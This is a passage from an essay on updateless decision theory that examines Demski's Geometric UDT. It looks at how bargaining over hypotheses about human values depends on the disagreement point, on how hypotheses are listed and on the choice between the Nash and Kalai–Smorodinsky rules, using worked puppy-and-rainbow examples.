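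The bargained prior is easiest to understand as a share of influence after an adjustment for units, but it could also be called a probability. Riedener's *Uncertain Values* uses facts about which options are better to explain what probabilities over theories, and comparisons between their stakes, mean. On this account, someone who judged the bargained policy better in enough cases could call the weights behind it her probabilities, but she could not also give those weights as her reason for the judgement.

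The credence reading has its own weakness, which is that there may be no fact for the credence to be about. Commenting on Garrabrant's essay, Charlie Steiner argued that humans are physical systems without utility functions, and that giving them one is modelling, on which people can reach an impasse. Suppose there are two equally good models of humanity, one in which we value puppies and one in which we value rainbows. No observation in the first three seconds or afterwards would show which is right. The builders would then have to decide how much influence to give each model, and they could not work that out from their honest credences.

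## How the result depends on the terms of the bargain

A bargain can set how much influence each value hypothesis gets, but only after someone has decided what happens if bargaining fails, which hypotheses are included, and what rule determines the outcome. If those decisions are arbitrary, so are the resulting weights, and an agent has little reason to prefer them to its credences.

### What happens if the talks fail

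*Geometric UDT* uses the updateful policy as the disagreement point. Demski's machine sees conclusive evidence, so this policy gives the people in each world what they value. When the evidence is weaker, it may not do so. In the nosy puppies case, the same thresholds apply to an updateful machine's credence after updating as to an updateless machine's prior. The updateful machine makes puppies only if that credence is above about 52.6%, or about 92% if a universe of rainbows is worth 1,000.

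Suppose rainbows are worth 1,000 and the machine's observations point to the true hypothesis 80% of the time. The machine starts from even odds, so its credence in puppies never rises above 80%, and it makes rainbows whatever it observes. The disagreement point is then 2,000 for the rainbow hypothesis and zero for the puppy hypothesis. Making any puppies would leave the rainbow hypothesis with less than 2,000, so the bargain produces rainbows in both worlds, as the honest prior does. The puppy hypothesis gets nothing, which is also what it would have got from an updateful machine.

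Demski also mentions another default, Thompson sampling. The machine picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its updated credences, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the puppy world it makes puppies with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and in the rainbow world with probability 32%. The expected total across the two worlds is one universe of puppies and one of rainbows, so the disagreement point is 1,000 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis. No trade would benefit both hypotheses, so the puppy hypothesis stays at 90.

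Bargaining can recover the value lost by acting at random. If neither hypothesis is nosy and rainbows are again worth 100, sampling scores 68 under the rainbow hypothesis and about 61 under the puppy hypothesis. Always following the evidence does better under both, scoring 80 and 72, and the Nash rule selects it.

Choosing between these defaults is a matter of judgement, because no fact settles it. If talks between a union and an employer fail, there may be a strike, and they can each ask what it would do to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so nothing in particular would happen if the bargaining failed. Besides the worst available outcome, they consider letting a theory picked at random decide, with each theory's chance equal to its credence, and outside defaults such as doing nothing. They judge a disagreement point by whether it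 leads to sensible advice.

The worst available outcome can fail that test. In one example, Abdullah has to choose between four grant applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures or only humans have moral status.

| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
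| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are worse than cash on both views, so Abdullah should choose as if nobody had proposed them. Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores on the two views are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease has the highest product of gains over those scores, 5 × 9 = 45. With them, the worst scores are −50 and 0, and cash wins with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores among Pareto-optimal options only, which prevents this change. An updateful default also prevents it, since an updateful machine never picks an option that is worse than another under every hypothesis.

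A bad disagreement point can also let a theory the agent hardly believes determine the decision. Suppose Heiyau is 99% confident in common-sense morality and 1% confident that insects matter enormously. Each theory's favourite option scores 1 by that theory and 0 by the other. If failure to agree would score −100 by common sense and 0 by the insect theory, the weighted Nash rule devotes everything to insects. By the common-sense scores, the two options are better than failure by 101 and 100, so the difference between them has little effect on the result.

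One reason to use Demski's default is that the builders could have made an updateful machine. But they could also have made an updateless machine with an honest prior. If that were the default in the three-policy case, where each world is better suited to making what the other hypothesis values, the machine would make rainbows in both worlds. The rainbow hypothesis would already have the most it could get, so no bargain would change anything. Choosing the updateful policy as the default therefore already assumes that evidence should count.

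The updateful default is at least not a threat, because Demski's machine computes it without considering the bargain. A hypothesis can still benefit from it by luck, as the lizards do when they happen to reward updateful behaviour. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by contrast, Diffractor examines a rule under which each side chooses its fallback to influence the deal. Someone who acquires a weapon that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid can then demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor would rather count only fallbacks that each side would want to carry out if the talks broke down, but there can be many of these, and Diffractor found no principled way to choose one.

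### How much to pay Omega

In Demski's example of five offers on one coin toss, an agent with $500 paid twice if the disagreement point was $0 and never if it was $500. The values in between show how sensitive the result is. Suppose the agent can pay any amount x up to $500, and that each dollar would have brought it $100 on heads. If the disagreement point is D dollars in both cases, the agent maximises

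(500 + 100x − D)(500 − x − D),

which peaks at x = 0.495 × (500 − D). It pays just under half of whatever it has above the disagreement point.

| Disagreement point | Total payment |
|---|---|
| $0 | $247.50 |
| $250 | $123.75 |
| $400 | $49.50 |
| $500 | $0 |

The bargained weight on heads is 1/101 for the first three disagreement points. An agent with that weight is indifferent between all four payments, so two agents with the same bargained prior can behave quite differently.

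Under Geometric UDT the disagreement point is $500, because an updateful agent would keep its money. The agent therefore never pays, even for a prize of a billion dollars.

It might pay as part of a larger deal, as Demski hoped. Suppose Omega makes a second offer on the same toss with heads and tails swapped, asking for $100 on heads and paying $10,000 on tails. An agent that accepts both offers gains $9,900 however the coin lands.

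The agent also pays when there is only one offer, if heads and tails are not separate parties. Suppose it divides its prior only into a puppy hypothesis and a rainbow hypothesis, and money is equally useful under both. Each hypothesis includes a 50% chance of heads, so paying is worth $4,950 under each, and both gain. If the agent instead splits each hypothesis into a heads version and a tails version, the tails versions lose by paying, so there is no deal.

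In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski ends the discussion of bargaining by asking whether an agent should take a geometric mean over the things it should update on and an arithmetic mean over the things it should be updateless about. Geometric UDT does roughly that, because it averages over uncertainty within a hypothesis and bargains over uncertainty between hypotheses. But it has no rule for where one hypothesis ends and the next begins.

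### Which hypotheses to list

If the agent treats its whole prior as a single hypothesis, the bargain has one party and one gain to maximise. The policy that maximises this gain is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's honest credences, so the bargain gives the same result as acting on the honest prior. Each further division of the prior into separate hypotheses adds a party that might veto a policy, and protects interests that the agent could have sacrificed by acting on the honest prior.

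Listing a hypothesis twice can also change the outcome. In the nosy puppies case with the original utilities, suppose that failure to agree would score zero under both hypotheses. If the machine gives puppies a share s of the two worlds, the outcome scores 200(1 − s) under the rainbow hypothesis and 180s under the puppy hypothesis. The machine maximises the product of these scores at s = 1/2, where they are 100 and 90. If the builders list the puppy hypothesis twice, its score enters the product twice, so the machine maximises (1 − s)s² and chooses s = 2/3. The scores become about 67 and 120, although nobody has learned anything about what humans value.

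Demski's weighted formula undoes the shift and returns the scores to 100 and 90, because the powers on the two copies add up to the power on the original. This works for exact copies, but it doesn't help with the heads and tails versions of a hypothesis, which rank outcomes differently.

The weighted formula doesn't favour improbable hypotheses, even when gains are below 1. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the gain under the probable hypothesis multiplies the product by 1.87, while doubling the gain under the improbable one multiplies it by only 1.07. These factors are the same whatever units the builders use.

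### Opposite hypotheses

The Nash rule allows only policies that leave no party below the disagreement point. This is a problem when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Suppose the builders in the three-policy case add a third hypothesis, that humans hate rainbows, under which every rainbow scores −4 in any world. To keep the sums simple, assume the machine can't make either thing in the world where this hypothesis is true.

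Updating produces 50 rainbows and 50 puppies, for scores of 200, 50 and −200. The trade that the bargain previously selected would raise the rainbow hypothesis's score to 600 but lower the opposite hypothesis's score to −600, so the restriction now rules out that trade.

The machine could still do better than updating by making the same 50 rainbows in a third of the puppy world, where they are easier to make, and filling the rest of both worlds with puppies. That would produce about 183 puppies instead of 50. But the two hypotheses about rainbows would gain nothing, so the product would be zero, the same as for updating. Demski acknowledges that the formula is indifferent between such an improvement and the default. Weighting by probability doesn't help, even if an opposite has a credence of only one in a million, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

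The builders could leave any hypothesis that cannot gain out of the product, while still protecting it from losses. The machine would then make the 183 puppies, though the rainbow hypothesis would stay at 200. The builders should not drop the pair from the bargaining altogether, because the puppy hypothesis would then be the only party left, and the machine would make only puppies.

Nearly opposite hypotheses cause a similar problem. If the third hypothesis also gave each puppy a value of 0.4, all three hypotheses could gain a little, but the Nash rule would raise the rainbow hypothesis only to about 226. Opposite hypotheses are much less of a problem under an honest prior. If an agent has a 49% credence that humans love rainbows and a 1% credence that they hate them just as strongly, rainbows get the same weight as they would from a 48% credence that humans love them.

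Demski expects the extreme case, in which every hypothesis has an exact opposite, to be common with machine learning. For instance, reversing the sign of the output turns a neural network that scores outcomes into its opposite. Whatever is better under one hypothesis is worse under another, so no policy improves on any other for all of them. The bargain therefore stays at the disagreement point, and the machine just updates. A prior that gives each hypothesis the same weight as its opposite would justify this policy, but it would justify every other policy equally well. Nash did not intend his theory for such cases, since he considered only those in which both parties could gain.

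As a solution, Demski suggests a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values. The policy then has to be Pareto-optimal only for the hypotheses in that set. If the builders think it 1% likely that humans hate rainbows, they can leave that hypothesis out, and the trade becomes possible again. They could exclude Lizard World in the same way, so that it no longer prevents the agent from paying Omega.

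But a hypothesis outside the coalition has no guaranteed minimum. If humans do hate rainbows, the trade takes them from −200 to −600, far worse than updating would have done. Demski's main argument for the bargain was that it serves people's true values better than updating does, whatever those values are. With a coalition, the builders can say only that it probably does, and that probability comes from their honest credences. If they distrust those credences too much to maximise expected utility with them, it is odd to use the same credences to decide which hypotheses to protect.

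A coalition also works only if one side of each opposing pair is improbable. Suppose the builders are 60% confident that it is good to create more people and 40% confident that it is equally bad. Any coalition that leaves out one side has at least a 40% chance of excluding the truth. If the builders choose the members in advance, later evidence cannot bring back a hypothesis they left out.

### A different bargaining rule

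Demski chose the Nash rule "mostly out of habit". *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) presents the best-known alternative. This rule first finds the most each party could gain without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. It then gives every party the same fraction of its own maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Like the Nash rule, it doesn't depend on the units of utility.

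The two rules often agree. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that they pick the same point whenever the Pareto frontier is a straight line, as it is in the nosy puppies case. They also agree in the original three-policy case, even though its frontier bends. In that case, the rainbow hypothesis could gain at most 533 over updating and the puppy hypothesis at most 133, and the trade gives each 75% of its maximum gain.

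Now suppose the machine can make at most 150 puppies. The trade needs exactly 150, so it is still possible, and the Nash rule still selects it. But the most the puppy hypothesis can gain falls from 133 to 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives each hypothesis 80% of its maximum gain, for scores of about 627 and 130. The puppy hypothesis loses 20 units, even though the limit removed only options that neither rule had selected.

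The Nash rule can, oddly, leave a hypothesis worse off when new options are added. Suppose two hypotheses could each gain at most 100, and the best compromise gives both of them 75. An invention then makes possible a policy that gives the first 100 and the second 70. The Nash rule adopts it, so the second hypothesis loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead raises both to about 77. Its central condition, as Kıbrıs explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), is that a party must not lose when new options appear that leave unchanged the most the other parties could gain.

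A third rule gives every party the same gain, which makes sense only if the parties' utilities have a common scale. In the three-policy case, it scores about 323 and 173. Maximising the total means choosing rainbows in both worlds, which scores 800 and 0. The Nash rule falls between these two rules here, but Rachmilevitch showed in 2023 that it doesn't always do so with three or more parties. Suppose three hypotheses share a universe, and the whole of it would be worth 10 to the first, 5 to the second and 1 to the third. Maximising the total gives everything to the first, while equal gains come to about 0.77 each. The Nash rule gives each a third of the universe, so the second hypothesis gets 1.67, more than under either of the other rules. With a long list of hypotheses, the builders therefore can't assume that the Nash rule is a compromise between total value and equality.

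Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two ways of looking at a negotiation lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it. Builders who are hoping for puppies can do the same, although value hypotheses can't. One argument for the Nash rule doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Kıbrıs describes a game, devised by the economist Eric van Damme, in which each of two parties proposes a bargaining rule. If the proposals conflict, neither party can get more than its own rule would have given it, and they apply both rules again to the options that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to propose the Nash rule. This gives two people a good reason to settle on it, but it is a weaker reason for the builders, because the game begins with the parties and the disagreement point already fixed.
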